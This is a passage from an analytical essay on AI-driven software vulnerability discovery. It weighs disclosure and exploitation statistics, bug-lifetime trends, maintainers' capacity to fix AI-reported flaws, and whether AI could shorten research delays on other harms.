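Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, mostly because a smaller share were already being exploited on the day of disclosure. But the number exploited did not change, so much of the fall may simply reflect the larger number of disclosures. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm in the first months. They don't yet show fewer attacks, but that benefit could take years to appear, since attackers might not have exploited some of the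 flaws that firms removed until much later.

Mosk also counts disclosed flaws, not remaining ones, so the study can't show whether the number remaining is falling. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to answer that question for earlier years. If developers had been fixing flaws faster than they added them, mostly old flaws would have been left to find, and the distribution of flaw lifetimes should have changed shape. It stayed exponential while the average lifetime rose by 43 days a year, so they thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. Their data end in 2020, and AI search may have reversed this since then.

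Qu's more hopeful figures may not reflect a real improvement in how quickly developers find kernel bugs. Developers found 54% of the bugs introduced in 2018 within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. But these percentages cover only bugs found by January 2026, which gave developers about seven and a half years to find the 2018 bugs and about three and a half to find the 2022 bugs. If a fifth of the 2018 bugs took longer than three and a half years to find, leaving those out would raise 54% to 68% without any real improvement.

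Fixing flaws is a further obstacle, though more for users than for training. In the example where writing and search both become ten times faster, the number of hidden flaws stays at 400, but maintainers have to fix 1,000 a year instead of 100. Large firms can hire more people or use AI for this, but volunteers often can't. Pesoli and Errico (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI can multiply reports to open-source projects while the capacity to check and fix them stays much the same. By November 2026, Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed. AI may also do some of the fixing. IlSoftware.it reported that Anthropic's model drafted a fix for the EDK II flaw, which researchers then checked.

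Better prediction could also help with other harms. The 44 years between the first CFC refrigerators and Molina and Rowland's warning were a delay in research, and AI that speeds up research could shorten such delays, even though the gas would rise no faster. How much it could shorten them depends on how much of the missing knowledge can be worked out from known facts and how much needs new measurements. For mortgages, AI could analyse old records better and compare more countries, but it can't add new house-price crashes to the record.
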